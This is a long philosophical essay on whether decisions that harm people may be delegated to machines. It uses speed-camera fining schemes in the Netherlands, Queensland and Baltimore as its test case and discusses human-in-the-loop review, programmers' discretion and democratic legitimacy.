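# Whether moral decisions that harm people can be delegated to machines: the case of speed cameras

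## How a speed camera fines a driver, and the argument drawn from it

A speed camera measures the speed of passing vehicles and photographs those that exceed a set threshold. In many countries the photograph opens an administrative case, in which an authority traces the vehicle through its number plate and fines its registered keeper. In some places the driver also receives penalty points or loses their licence. Much of this happens without anyone asking who was driving or why they were speeding.

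Many people hold that certain decisions should stay with human beings, and a broad version of this view covers every decision that harms somebody. To delegate a decision is to arrange for another agent, or a device, to make a decision one would otherwise make oneself. Speed camera schemes look like a case in which whole societies delegated a harmful decision to machines years ago. If they were right to do so, the broad view is false, and people who object to delegating some other decision need to explain how it differs. The strength of this argument depends on what a camera scheme does to a person and which parts of it a machine carries out.

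### One car through the Dutch scheme

The Netherlands fines minor traffic offences under a 1990 law, the Mulder Act. Before then, police or prosecutors offered offenders a settlement, but many people ignored the offer, and their cases went to the criminal courts. The Act replaced the offer with a fine that stands unless the person contests it. *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025), the first full evaluation of the law, reports that the authorities imposed nearly eight million such fines in 2024, most of them for speeding detected by automatic equipment. Speeding fines brought in €460 million in 2025, according to *Dutch traffic fines among Europe's highest* (NL Times, 2026).

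A car is driving through a built-up area where the limit is 50 km/h, and a fixed camera stands beside the road. The prosecution service's central processing office owns the camera and decides, together with the police, when to switch it on. The camera measures the car's speed and takes a picture.

Authorities base a fine on a corrected speed, which allows for error in the instrument. For hand-held laser guns, the prosecution service's instruction requires officers to record both the measured speed and the corrected one. The private website SpeedingEurope gives an unofficial Dutch tolerance of 3 km/h for measured speeds up to 100 km/h and 3% above that, plus a further correction of 3 km/h. The example does not depend on these figures, so suppose the car's corrected speed was 60 km/h, 10 km/h over the limit.

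The picture goes straight to the Central Fine Collection Agency (CJIB in Dutch), where a person looks at it. In its *Besluit n.a.v. WOO-verzoek van 20 oktober 2023* (2024), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, CJIB explains that its own enforcement officers assess photographs from fixed cameras and average-speed checks, while police officers assess those from mobile radar. De Wilde and Nauta add that the agency's officers examine every photograph by hand. If the officer agrees that the picture shows an offence, they impose the fine. Nobody asks whether the driver had a justification or was to blame, as a criminal court would have to, though the officer can choose to drop the case.

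The number plate identifies the vehicle's registered keeper, who must pay the fine even though, as the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV notes in *Which are the sanction types for traffic violations?*, the keeper is not always the driver. This is a form of strict liability, which does not depend on what the person knew or intended. The statute obliges the prosecutor to cancel the fine in only three situations: someone used the car against the keeper's will and the keeper could not reasonably have prevented it, a business had hired it out on a written contract of three months or less, or the keeper had already disposed of it. A statement from a friend who was driving does not oblige the prosecutor to cancel it. A keeper named Falk, who said he had lent his car to someone else, challenged this at the European Court of Human Rights, which accepted the Dutch arrangement in 2004.

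The agency's computer then reads the amount of the fine from a table attached to the law. For 2026, IamExpat's *Traffic fines in the Netherlands* lists €46 for driving 5 km/h over the limit in a built-up area, €95 for 10 and €179 for 15, plus €9 in administrative costs. The keeper in the example therefore owes €104. The amount would be the same for a surgeon or a student, whatever the reason for the journey.

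The notice gives the time, place and offence, the amount of the fine and the payment deadline. It does not include the photograph, but the keeper can view it online. CJIB's public guidance allows eight weeks for payment and six weeks for anyone who disagrees to write to the prosecution service. A keeper who loses there can go to a local judge, after depositing a security, and then to the court of appeal at Arnhem-Leeuwarden. Prosecutors and judges can reduce the fine, even to zero, for special circumstances, but the appeal court has made clear that it will rarely depart from the standard tariff because of ordinary misfortune.

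If the keeper does nothing, a first reminder adds 50% to the fine and a second doubles the result, so €95 becomes €142.50 and then €285. The agency can then take money from the keeper's bank account or send a bailiff. As a last resort, the authorities can take away the keeper's driving licence, take the vehicle out of use or, in rare cases, detain a keeper who can pay but refuses to. The agency eventually collects 93% of the fines.

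### Where the humans are

*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) offers terms for describing schemes like this one. It divides enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. Surveillance covers everything up to the finding that somebody may have broken the law. Analysis identifies the suspect, decides guilt and sets the sentence. Action carries out the sentence. In the paper's example, a red-light camera photographs a car (surveillance), a computer looks up the owner's address from the plate (analysis), and a machine prints and posts the ticket (action).

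The Dutch speed fine fits this division easily enough. Measuring and photographing the car is surveillance, and sending the notice and adding surcharges is action. The plate lookup, the officer's check and the tariff table come in between. Machines are used in all three stages, and the officer is involved only in the middle one.

Hartzog and colleagues care about the division because automating one stage changes the load on the next. In an earlier experiment they found that software sampling a driver's speed continuously could issue more than 500 tickets during a single one-hour commute, on a route where at most two police cars were stationed on any given day. No office could review that by hand, so cheap surveillance creates pressure to automate the analysis as well. (The number also shows how much turns on dull settings such as how often to measure and how much tolerance to allow.)

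A human is in the loop if the process needs their approval before anything happens to the person affected. The Dutch officer who looks at the photograph is in the loop, because the officer must approve each fine. If the computer instead sent each notice by itself, while an officer watched the queue and could pull out any that looked wrong, that officer would be on the loop, since the machine would act unless a human stopped it. The difference matters when the officer is ill or the queue is long, because the second system would still send notices that nobody had checked.

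The Dutch scheme also has a third arrangement, review after the fact, in which the prosecutor looks at a case only once the keeper has received the fine and complained. De Wilde and Nauta report that people contested a little over 6% of all fines under the Act in 2023, and that a third of those contests ended in cancellation. That cancellation rate is little guide to the other 94%, because people who contest a fine presumably have better grounds than people who simply pay. Because so few fines are contested, review on complaint leaves the great majority of cases unexamined. In a scheme with no other human check, most people would pay a fine that no official had ever considered.

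Hartzog and colleagues recommend a human check after whichever step is automated. If surveillance is automated, a person looks at the flagged data; if analysis is automated, a person reviews the finding; and if the penalty is issued automatically, a person hears the appeal.

### Why a deserved fine is still a harm

To harm a person is to make that person worse off in some respect, whether or not there is a good justification. The fine harms the keeper in this sense because it leaves the keeper €104 poorer. The fact that the car was speeding may mean the keeper has no ground for complaint, but it does not reduce the loss. A fine has to make people worse off in order to deter them. Because "harm" usually implies wrongdoing, readers who prefer to reserve the word for wrongful losses can substitute "loss" throughout without changing the argument.

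The officials who collect the fines take the loss seriously. Dutch News' *Traffic fines have become excessive* (2025) quotes Hazelhoff, the departing head of the collection agency, who warned that an unpaid fine can reach 300% of the original sum and push people into financial difficulty. In CJIB's *(Verkeers)boetes en oplopende betalingsproblemen* (April 2026), the agency asked for gentler surcharges and a change to its payment plans, which cover only sums of €75 or more. The 2026 fine for driving 5 km/h over the limit is €55 including costs, so a keeper who cannot pay it at once has to wait for a surcharge before they can pay in instalments.

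Imposing the fine is also a normative decision, that is, a decision about what ought to be done to someone, or what they deserve or owe. A radar set can establish, rightly or wrongly, that a car was doing 60, but no number of such findings can establish that someone should pay €95. Somebody had to judge that driving ten over the limit warrants a fine, that the car's keeper should pay it when nobody knows who was driving, and that €95 is the right amount. De Wilde and Nauta calculate that Dutch fines have risen by some 220% since 1994 while consumer prices rose about 70%, partly because ministers raised fines to close gaps in the budget. Hazelhoff complained that the fine for using a phone at the wheel is now €430, more than the fine for a first assault that causes no injury. He was comparing what the two acts deserve, which would make no sense if a fine merely recorded an event.

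Fining a driver needs a moral justification even if the offence is "ethically neutral", the condition set by the Dutch committee that advises on which offences belong under the Act. The term describes the offence: crossing a solid line or driving at 55 in a 50 zone is little evidence of bad character, so the scheme can skip the question of blame. Although Dutch law calls these fines administrative, the European Court of Human Rights treats them as criminal charges for the purposes of the right to a fair trial.

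### The argument and the test it yields

People can draw the following argument from this. It does not seem to have appeared in print in this form, so it is best read as a reconstruction.

1. Fining a driver for speeding is a normative decision that harms the driver.
2. Camera schemes let a machine take this decision with no human in the loop, and few people demand one.
3. This is permissible.
4. So it is false that a human must take every decision that harms a person.
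5. So anyone who opposes delegating some other harmful decision must name a relevant feature of it that the speed fine lacks.

Steps 1 to 3 support step 4 by providing a single counterexample, just as one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white. Step 4 is therefore modest. It would hold even if speeding fines were the only harmful decision that a machine may make.

Step 5 also needs the principle, which hardly anyone rejects, that decisions alike in every relevant respect are equally permissible or equally wrong. If an objector cannot name a relevant difference between a parole decision and a speeding fine, that is a problem for the objector's views, but it does not show that parole by computer is acceptable. There may be a difference that is hard to put into words, or automating the fine may have been a mistake. A cautious person could also insist that whoever wants to delegate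 a decision should first show that it resembles the fine closely enough.

The first step needs a small correction, because the Dutch scheme harms the vehicle's keeper, who may not have been driving. If anything, this makes the example stronger, since some of the people who pay did nothing wrong.

Step 2 is harder to defend. As stated, it is false of the Netherlands, because an officer looks at each photograph and can drop the case. Defenders of the argument can pick a different scheme, since schemes differ in how much human checking they include, and European data-protection regulators class a fine imposed purely on camera evidence as an automated decision. Or they can weaken the step. In the Dutch scheme, a human confirms that the picture shows an offence, but nobody has to consider who was driving, why, or whether €104 would be hard for them to pay before the fine goes out. This weaker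 premise supports only the weaker conclusion that a person may be harmed without a human first weighing their case. That conclusion still matters, because many people who ask for human control want a human to do that weighing.

The Dutch complaints described above concern the size of the fines and the surcharges. None of the complainants asks for more officers to look at the photographs. But officers already do this, so the lack of such requests is weak evidence of how the public would react if the officers were removed.

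Step 3 makes a moral claim, and the law gives it only limited support. Dutch courts came close to the question in a case about vehicle registration, where a computer compares registers every day to find cars without insurance or a valid inspection. The court of appeal at Arnhem-Leeuwarden refused to uphold a resulting fine because it believed the process was fully automatic and so left too much room for special circumstances that nobody had examined. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling in February 2016, as the minister reported in a written answer to the Tweede Kamer (2016), the lower house of parliament. It held that an official can have the power to impose the fine without first looking for special circumstances. The European Court of Human Rights had already found in *Romet* (2012) that fines after a register check respect the presumption of innocence, provided the person has the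 chance to contest them. These courts therefore approved fines that came with a right to contest them. If the moral case for cameras depends on that right as much as the legal case does, step 3 covers only harms that a person survives and can appeal against.

Even with these repairs, the argument can be used to test any objection to letting a machine make a particular decision. If the objection also applies to speed cameras, anyone who holds it must either object to the cameras too or narrow the objection until it no longer applies to them.

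It can be reasonable to accept that an objection to delegating moral decisions to machines also applies to speed cameras. Hartzog and colleagues argue that a finding of guilt should not rest wholly with an inflexible program, because its designers must fix every response in advance and will not have foreseen, say, the driver rushing someone to hospital. A scheme that sent out fines with no human review of the finding would fail by this standard, and they would want a human put back into it. Their objection is consistent, but it applies to traffic fines as well as to more serious decisions.

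A weaker objection is that nobody should be made to suffer by something that does not understand suffering. A radar set understands nothing, so this objection implies that every automatic speeding fine is wrong. A few people will accept that. Most will prefer to say that understanding matters only where the decision calls for it, or only where a great deal is at stake. This changes the claim from one about machines in general to one about particular decisions and what they require, which other people can examine.

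The five steps are barely an objection to the view that letting a machine decide to harm someone is always bad in some way, but that the low cost and deterrent effect of automated speeding fines outweigh this. Someone who holds this view can consistently accept steps 3 and 4. The feature she has to name at step 5 is then a matter of degree, either that more is at stake for the person harmed or that less is gained by removing the human from the decision.

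The Dutch advisory committee already uses some of the candidate features. It reserves the Act's fixed tariff for conduct that is ethically neutral, that officials can establish objectively, and that has caused no injury or damage. When de Wilde and Nauta asked the people who run the system whether it should also cover offences such as riding a train without a ticket, they found no support for the idea. Fare-dodging may not always be ethically neutral, it is not a traffic offence, and the offender is often hard to identify because a passenger has no number plate.

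## Who makes the decision: the lawmaker, the programmer or the camera

The first step of the argument is that a speeding fine is a normative decision, and the second is that a machine makes it. Someone could accept the first step but deny that the machine has any part in the decision. They could say that Dutch lawmakers decided that driving 10 km/h over the limit warrants a €95 fine, and that the camera only identifies the cars that meet this description. If so, nobody has delegated a moral decision to a machine, and speed cameras are not a counterexample to the view that humans must make every decision that harms a person.

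### The camera as a time lock

Suppose a bank manager sets the vault to stay locked until eight in the morning, and a clerk who has left her medicine inside has to go without it all night. The manager made the decision when he set the timer, and he made it for everyone at once. The lock keeps the clerk from her medicine, but it would be odd to say that the lock decided she should go without it. A car-park barrier that stays down for anyone without a paid ticket works in the same way.

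The objection relies on a distinction between two kinds of decision. A rule-setting decision settles something in advance for all cases, such as the speed limit, the tolerance or the size of the fine. A case decision applies a rule or a penalty to one person. According to the objection, all the moral choice in a speeding fine lies in setting the rule. An undated commentary on Worldcrunch makes a similar claim about software in general, calling program code an instrument that "executes a norm but does not set it". The commentary also warns that code exposes people to the arbitrary will of programmers, who can delete a line whenever they like. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because programmers would have no arbitrary power if code only executed norms that others had set.

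The opposing view is that applying a rule to a person is a separate decision from making the rule. Before a car's keeper owes €104, someone has to decide that the rule covers the car and should be applied. In the Dutch scheme an officer decides this and can drop the case. Similarly, a judge who imposes a mandatory minimum sentence does not choose its length, but she still sentences the defendant, and she can resign if she finds the minimum intolerable.

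But the judge counts as deciding because, unlike a camera, she could do something else. If the officer were taken out of the Dutch scheme, the keeper would therefore be fined without any decision on the case, by a person or by the camera. That seems the most accurate description of a fully automatic scheme.

The argument can meet this objection if step 2 is changed to say that camera schemes let a machine determine whether a particular person pays, under a rule that humans set, without any human deciding that this person should pay. Many opponents of automation object to exactly that. For example, a parole computer might refuse release to every prisoner with two earlier convictions. Humans would have written that rule too, and the computer would only count convictions. Most people who object to parole by computer would still object after learning this, so they cannot use the same fact to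 excuse the camera.

The comparison with a time lock also assumes that the legislature's rule is complete, leaving no choices to whoever builds the device. This is nearly true of a vault timer, and researchers have tested whether it is true of a speed limit.

### Fifty-two programs for one drive

A speed limit looks like the easiest law to automate. There is a number on a sign and a number from an instrument, and the driver's state of mind does not matter. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues presented an experiment on turning such a law into software, under the title *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

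Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes how researchers paired speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius with a realistic set of speed limits they had compiled by hand. They gave both datasets to third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, who had two weeks to write a program that would find the violations and issue mock tickets. One group had instructions to implement "the letter of the law". Another also received a written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and a third received the specification and a spoken briefing.

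There were 52 programmers, each working alone on the same drive of about an hour, according to the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* The number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. (The commute with more than 500 tickets that Hartzog and colleagues mention seems to be this one.)

The programmers all had exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, but they disagreed about how to count and judge offences, which the limit doesn't specify. They differed over whether twenty readings in a row above the limit are one offence or twenty, whether speeding for longer makes the offence worse, and whether the program should ignore a small excess. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes the last question as a choice between the letter of the law and its intent. A police officer with a speed gun rarely has to decide how many offences to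 count, because he takes a reading and stops the car.

The drive also showed that the strictest programs would have ticketed even a driver who was trying to comply, because on hilly roads the car crept over the limit with the cruise control set exactly to it. Afterwards the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own software. According to Robohub, all but one said no, and she would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

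The experiment shows that a speed limit alone does not determine how much a driver should be fined for a given drive, and that somebody has to add to it before a machine can enforce it. It does not show that existing cameras are arbitrary. The programmers were students with no legal training, the tickets were not real, and a police authority that bought such software would presumably tell the supplier how to count violations. The counting problem also barely arises for a fixed camera, because it takes its reading at one spot.

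Shay and colleagues similarly concluded that code executes without bias once it is written, but that drafting it introduces bias, which can vary widely unless the responsible authority writes a specification and tests the result. They also warned against leaving the coding to outside contractors, because seemingly minor details require decisions by someone with rule-making authority.

### Ten readings and what they cost

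In a hypothetical example, a car passes through a 50 km/h zone and a sensor records its speed ten times: 49, 51, 52, 50, 49, 53, 54, 49, 51, 50.

| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Each reading above 50 | 5 |
| Each unbroken run of readings above 50 | 3 |
| The trip as a whole, if any reading is above 50 | 1 |
| Each reading still above 50 after subtracting 3 km/h for instrument error | 1 |
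| Each reading more than 10% above 50 | 0 |

At a hypothetical flat rate of €50 a ticket, the same drive would cost between €0 and €250. Doubling the number of readings per minute would roughly double the first count, even though the car's movement would be the same.

The Uehiro Centre's post distinguishes the complaint that such a program gets a fact wrong from the complaint that some leniency would have been better. Subtracting 3 km/h mostly concerns the first, because it bears on whether the car really was above 50. The 10% tolerance concerns leniency, because it lets off a driver doing 54, who was over the limit. A program that counts by readings and one that counts by runs record the same speeds but differ in how many wrongs they count, much as people might disagree about whether a boy who takes five apples from one stall is guilty of five thefts. Choosing between these two programs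 is a normative decision, as defined here, because it affects what the driver owes.

Even the correction for instrument error involves a moral choice. A larger correction spares more innocent drivers but lets more guilty ones go, and no measurement can determine how many guilty drivers should go free to spare one innocent driver.

These moral choices are arguably trivial when the fine is €50. But in a country that withdrew a licence after four offences, the first program would cause this driver to lose their licence after a single trip in which the car never went faster than 54.

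### How baseball rewrote a clear rule

The obvious remedy is for the lawmaker to write everything down. This took Major League Baseball seven years, even though the league controls both the rulebook and the machine. In *Inside Baseball*, Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026) studied the league's automated ball-strike system by watching games, attending umpire training camps and interviewing seven league executives and eleven fans. The system uses high-speed cameras to determine whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, the space where a pitch counts against a batter who doesn't swing.

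Baseball's rulebook defines the strike zone as a three-dimensional box above home plate. Its top is the midpoint between the batter's shoulders and the top of his uniform trousers, and its bottom is just below his kneecap, both measured in his stance when he is ready to swing. The machine enforces a flat plane above the middle of the plate, reaching from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height when he stands upright.

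The league tried to measure batters in their stance but could not do so reliably, partly because the tracking system had no measurement point between hip and shoulder. It gave up and used percentages of the batter's height instead, which it chose by watching the game statistics. Executives wanted fewer strikeouts and walks because fans like to see the ball in play, and they tested upper edges between 51% and 56% of the batter's height. The league replaced the box with a plane because of curveballs, which drop sharply as they cross the plate. A curveball that clips the box is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires usually call it a ball. When the first version of the system followed the rulebook, players found the zone "unique" and "uncomfortable", and umpires warned that nobody would believe such calls. The league changed the machine to match what umpires usually call and left the written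 rule as it was.

The league departed from a well-known rule for engineering, commercial and customary reasons. The fans Wang and colleagues interviewed nevertheless praised the system's accuracy, and one put it at 99%. The system may well be that accurate when measured against its own zone rather than the one in the rule.

Wang and colleagues conclude that with speed cameras, too, "enforcement technology itself constitutes what the rule is". They note that many schemes fine drivers only from several miles per hour above the posted limit, partly to allow for calibration and partly because police officers do not write tickets for one mile per hour over, so cameras that did would quickly lose public support. For traffic law, the claim seems too strong. A vehicle's keeper can tell a judge that the authorities misapplied the limit, and the judge can agree, which would make no sense if the limit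 were whatever the camera enforced. But the claim is close to the truth for the large majority who never contest a fine, because the scheme's settings determine the speeds at which they are fined.

Automation can also change a law's effect even when the machine follows its wording exactly. The Uehiro post asks whether legislators who create strict liability assume, or even hope, that enforcement will miss some offences. Hartzog and colleagues argue for keeping some inefficiency in enforcement because many laws carry an unwritten expectation of leniency. Suppose a parliament sets a fine of €95, expecting the police to catch one offence in a hundred. A machine that catches every offence applies the statute to the letter, but it raises the average penalty per offence from the €0.95 that members expected to €95.

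### Who was entitled to choose

A contractor's programmer might decide that each unbroken run of readings counts as one offence. The choice may be sensible, and parliament might have made the same one if asked. A driver could still question whether the programmer had the authority to make it.

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) follows the philosopher Seth Lazar in distinguishing who may hold a power from how the holder should exercise it and for what ends. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that most criticism of automated decisions concerns fairness, accuracy or efficiency, none of which can establish who is entitled to decide. They give the example of a friend who is hopeless with money. Even if you would invest her savings better than she does, and only for her benefit, you are not entitled to take control of them.

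Automation raises the question of entitlement because it tends to bring in outside specialists, who then make substantive policy choices without the authorisation the original institution had. Stone and Mittelstadt cite COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in the United States for risk before trial and so gave its maker, Northpointe, some influence over who stays in custody. They think an institution may automate a power it legitimately holds without fresh approval, but needs approval for a new power or for an old one that automation has substantially changed. By that standard, parliament would not need to approve a camera that does what an officer with a speed gun already did, but it probably would need to approve software that reads a car's speed every second and issues a ticket each time the car is over the limit.

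Stone and Mittelstadt then consider three ways to make such a power legitimate. Consent has to be informed and voluntary, and a person who can only get to work by car has no reasonable way to refuse the cameras. Public reason, the requirement associated with John Rawls that power rest on grounds no reasonable person would reject, suits constitutional fundamentals but is too abstract for detailed questions. It probably couldn't settle, for example, whether a driver should get three tickets or one. They are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over the decision through representatives they elect and can hold to account. Real democracies fall short of equal influence, but Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree, so imperfect authorisation still provides some.

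Stone and Mittelstadt propose that public bodies set general guidelines for automated decisions and that experts make the technical choices. Parliament would therefore not have to write any code. Insurance has the same division of labour. Legislatures authorise insurance companies and limit what they may do, and the companies work out the premiums.

It is hard to tell which choices are technical. How often a sensor takes a reading can double the bill under the first program in the table, even though it looks like a pure engineering matter. Lawmakers could treat a setting as a matter of policy whenever it changes who pays or how much, but nearly every setting in a camera scheme does that to some extent, so they would have to restrict themselves to the ones with large effects. Such choices easily escape scrutiny. Robohub reports that Harry Surden, the commentator at the conference where Shay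 and colleagues presented their experiment, pointed out that popular tax software contains many legal judgments that the US tax authority accepts more or less without question.

Officials can sometimes be justified in enforcing a choice that was made without authority. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose government had no legitimate claim to rule but was still justified in enforcing its law against murder. Similarly, even if a driver is right that the programmer had no authority to choose the counting rule, it does not follow that every fine under it should be void. Step 3 of the argument is only that automatic fining is permissible, so the programmer's lack of authority weakens that step but does not necessarily defeat it.

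### Deciding for one and deciding for many

Even with the right people choosing, it is unclear whose judgment they should try to reproduce. Thoma, in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. A machine that isn't itself responsible for what it does acts on behalf of a human, who could be either a low-level or a high-level agent. A low-level agent is the person who would otherwise have faced the single choice, such as the driver of a car. A high-level agent is someone who controls many such choices at once, such as a designer or a regulator. Thoma argues that the two often want different things from the machine when there is risk.

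In Thoma's main example, a rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The expected number of lives saved is 1 at the first and 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 at the second. Designers normally aim for a risk-neutral system, which would always choose the second. Many thoughtful people would choose the first, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. For readers who doubt this, she suggests lowering the chance at the second accident to 34%. The expected number is then 1.02, so a risk-neutral system would still choose the second, but it is very hard to see what would be wrong with saving the one person for certain.

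Suppose a designer has to settle a hundred independent cases of the original choice with a single instruction. Always taking the safe option saves exactly 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. Caution seemed reasonable in one case, but over a hundred cases it seems to let about fifty more people die, on average, than gambling would.

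Thoma gives a second example with a driverless car. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing one pedestrian, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such situations, staying would kill about 300 people and changing lanes would kill about 200.

The advantage of risk neutrality sometimes takes longer to appear. In the 34% version of the rescue case, the gambling policy would still have a nearly 50% chance of doing worse than the safe one after a hundred repetitions, and it would take more than 30,000 repetitions to bring that chance below 0.5%. So the high-level view is decisive only for someone who controls enough cases, as the maker of a widely sold car might but a single rescue centre would not.

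Thoma leaves open which perspective machines should adopt. If they copy the cautious individual, more people will almost certainly die overall. If they follow the regulator, their choices will conflict with considered human judgment about the single case, and governments or companies will gain control over matters that individuals used to decide. But she insists that designers have to pick one perspective before they can state the problem.

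Thoma's examples concern lives, but a speed camera raises a version of the same problem. Suppose a certain reading leaves a 2% chance that the car was within the limit. An officer looking at one photograph might let it go, because she would hate to fine an innocent person. An authority with a million such readings a year can expect about 20,000 wrongful fines and 980,000 correct ones, give or take a few hundred. There is little uncertainty about the totals, but the authority still has to judge whether 980,000 correct fines are worth 20,000 wrongful ones. The totals also don't show who bears the mistakes. Thoma sets this worry aside in her cases, noting that expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk, ranks harming one person for certain equally with tossing a coin to decide which of two people to harm.

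This seems to weaken the time-lock objection. Humans did make a moral decision when they set the rule, as the objection claims, but they decided what to do about a million camera readings, while an officer decides what to do about one registered keeper. Those questions can have different right answers, even for someone whose values don't change.

### What stays with the case

For an offence like speeding, lawmakers can make much of the moral choice when they write the rule. A published regulation could include every line of the table, the acceptable rate of wrongful fines and an exemption for ambulances. An elected body could debate and change these provisions, which no one can do with the private habits of individual officers.

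The comparison with a time lock depends on somebody having chosen the rule. Wang and colleagues point out that when a model trained on data does the enforcing, the model itself becomes the rule, and that this rule is unstable for the people subject to it because the model's outputs are probabilistic. A legislature could authorise such a model, but it could not point to when it decided that people of a certain description should pay, whereas Dutch lawmakers can point to their table of fines. The comparison is therefore a much better defence of speed cameras than of trained systems.

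Even a written rule involves some choice, because the people who write it have to think of the exceptions in advance. Whether any list of exceptions could be long enough is a separate question, as is who should take the blame when a programmer gets the list wrong. But as long as the list might be incomplete, someone could usefully ask of each fine whether the people who set the rule would have wanted it in that case. If a scheme runs without anyone asking, the people who set the rules have also decided that the question is not worth an official's time. Dutch officers can still ask it, though it is less clear how well a photograph lets them answer it.

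## Whether humans are really absent, and whether drivers want them

Step 2 of the argument is that camera schemes fine people with no human in the loop, and that few people demand one. The Dutch scheme contradicts the first claim, because an officer looks at every photograph before a fine goes out. Schemes in the American city of Baltimore and the Australian state of Queensland also put humans between the camera and the fine. The reviewers in Baltimore missed obvious errors, while those in Queensland reject most of what the machine flags.

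### Who approves the fine

Until its contract ended in 2012, Xerox State and Local Solutions owned and ran Baltimore's speed cameras. According to Raw Story's *Baltimore man gets speed camera ticket for going 0 mph* (2012), Xerox said every ticket went through a two-step review, in which a police officer had to swear that the vehicle was going at least 12 mph over the limit. As Xerox described it, the review was stricter than the Dutch procedure, because the officer personally vouched for the speed.

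In Queensland's scheme for detecting phone and seatbelt offences, three people look at a photograph before a driver is fined. Cameras photograph passing drivers, and image-recognition software flags those who seem to be holding a phone or not wearing a belt. According to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025), an employee of the company that runs the cameras then looks at each flagged photograph. If the employee thinks it may show an offence, two officials at the state's revenue office review it and decide whether to issue a fine.

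The Dutch fine that follows the daily computer check of vehicle registers comes closest to a fine with no human involved, and it doesn't use a camera. Someone who wants step 2 to be literally true might therefore do better to argue from databases than from cameras. Three camera schemes are too few to show that a human approves every camera fine in the world, but they are enough to show that nobody can assume the opposite.

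### What a photograph can show

Approval protects a driver only if the person approving could notice a mistake. A reviewer checking for phone use can, because she has the same photograph that the software processed and can see whether the dark object in the driver's hand is a phone or a wallet.

Speed is harder for an officer to check from a single photograph, because a car doing 60 looks like a car doing 50. She can tell whether the number plate is legible, whether a second car in the frame might have triggered the radar, and perhaps whether the vehicle is an ambulance. But the speed comes from the instrument, and she has nothing to compare it with. The photograph also doesn't show why the driver was in a hurry.

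A second photograph can help an officer check the radar reading. At 38 mph a car covers about 17 metres a second, so a photograph taken half a second after the first should show it roughly 8.5 metres further along. If the road has marks at known distances, the officer can work out the car's speed from the two photographs. This takes much longer than glancing at one photograph, and somebody has to pay for the officer's time.

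The Queensland figures for 2024 show how much a human check can do when the offence is visible.

| Stage | Number | Share of the stage before |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the software | 208.4 million | |
| Reviews by the contractor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% |
| Reviews by revenue officials | 137,000 | 5% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% |

The contractor's staff rejected about 95% of what the software flagged, and the officials dropped about a sixth of the rest, so roughly one flag in 24 led to a fine. Without these reviews, Queensland would have sent up to 2.7 million notices instead of 114,000.

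These numbers aren't counts of drivers, because the software can assess the same photograph more than once. The 114,000 also includes fines that officials later withdrew. Nor do the numbers measure how badly the software would do on its own. The Queensland Audit Office explains that the large number of contractor reviews lets people check more of the software's results while its accuracy improves. Anyone planning to run the system unsupervised would presumably make it flag far fewer photographs, even though it would then miss more offenders.

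No human routinely checks the other 205.7 million assessments, in which the software flagged nothing and a mistake lets an offender go. Queensland has people check only the flagged photographs, where a mistake could cost an innocent driver money. Most people who ask for a human in the loop have in mind this kind of check, on machine output that could hurt someone.

The auditors still listed an inadequate human in the loop among the programme's ethical risks, and they criticised the transport department for not having done a full ethical risk assessment. The Queensland Parliament's *Public Briefing* (2025) records that Rachel Vagg, the state's Auditor-General, told a committee of MPs that keeping humans in the loop is an important control. The table shows that the software flagged more than twenty photographs for phone use for every one that led to a fine. Although the rule may be clear, this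 casts doubt, at least for phones, on one member's suggestion that an AI system would interpret transport law more easily because it is so black and white.

### A speeding ticket for a stationary car

In April 2012 Baltimore sent Daniel Doty a $40 ticket for driving at 38 mph in a 25 mph zone. WTOP's *Baltimore speed cam cites a stopped car* (2012) describes the two photographs that came with the ticket, which show his Mazda stopped at a red light with its brake lights on while traffic passes on the cross street. A three-second video clip also showed the car standing still. Doty told the *Baltimore Sun* it was as if someone had been "asleep at the switch". The contractor had a review process, and a police officer was also supposed to review the ticket.

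The city dropped Doty's ticket at his court hearing that December. Doty said the court declined to watch the video. A police spokesman blamed a "perfect storm of errors", according to the ABA Journal.

Other drivers besides Doty got bad tickets. CityLab's *A Plan to Fix Baltimore's Speed Cameras By Reversing the Incentives* (2014) reports that the *Sun* found at least seven of the city's 83 cameras prone to fining drivers who were not speeding. Xerox said it had found and shut down five such cameras, and the city put the error rate at 0.25%. WORLD's *Speed trap flap snares Baltimore officials* describes an audit, leaked afterwards, which found that more than 10% of the tickets from 37 cameras on one randomly chosen day in 2012 were wrong and another 26% were questionable.

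Baltimore issued 700,000 speed camera tickets in the 2012 fiscal year. About 1,750 of them would have been wrong at the city's error rate, and 70,000 at the audit's, which amounts to $2.8 million in fines that nobody owed. One day of data is weak evidence about a whole year, but even if the audit overstated the error rate tenfold, the true rate would still be four times the city's figure. The city eventually shut the network down.

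It is tempting to conclude that Baltimore needed more careful officers. That would have helped Doty, but it might not have helped many others. Suppose that 100 tickets in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, and that the photographs give away only ten of them, because in the other ninety the car really was moving, just more slowly than the radar reading. A perfectly attentive officer would stop ten wrong tickets and approve ninety. An officer who noticed only half of what was visible would approve ninety-five. Testing the radar properly would do far more good than replacing the second officer with the first. (The split between ten and ninety is invented, and nobody seems to have published the real one.)

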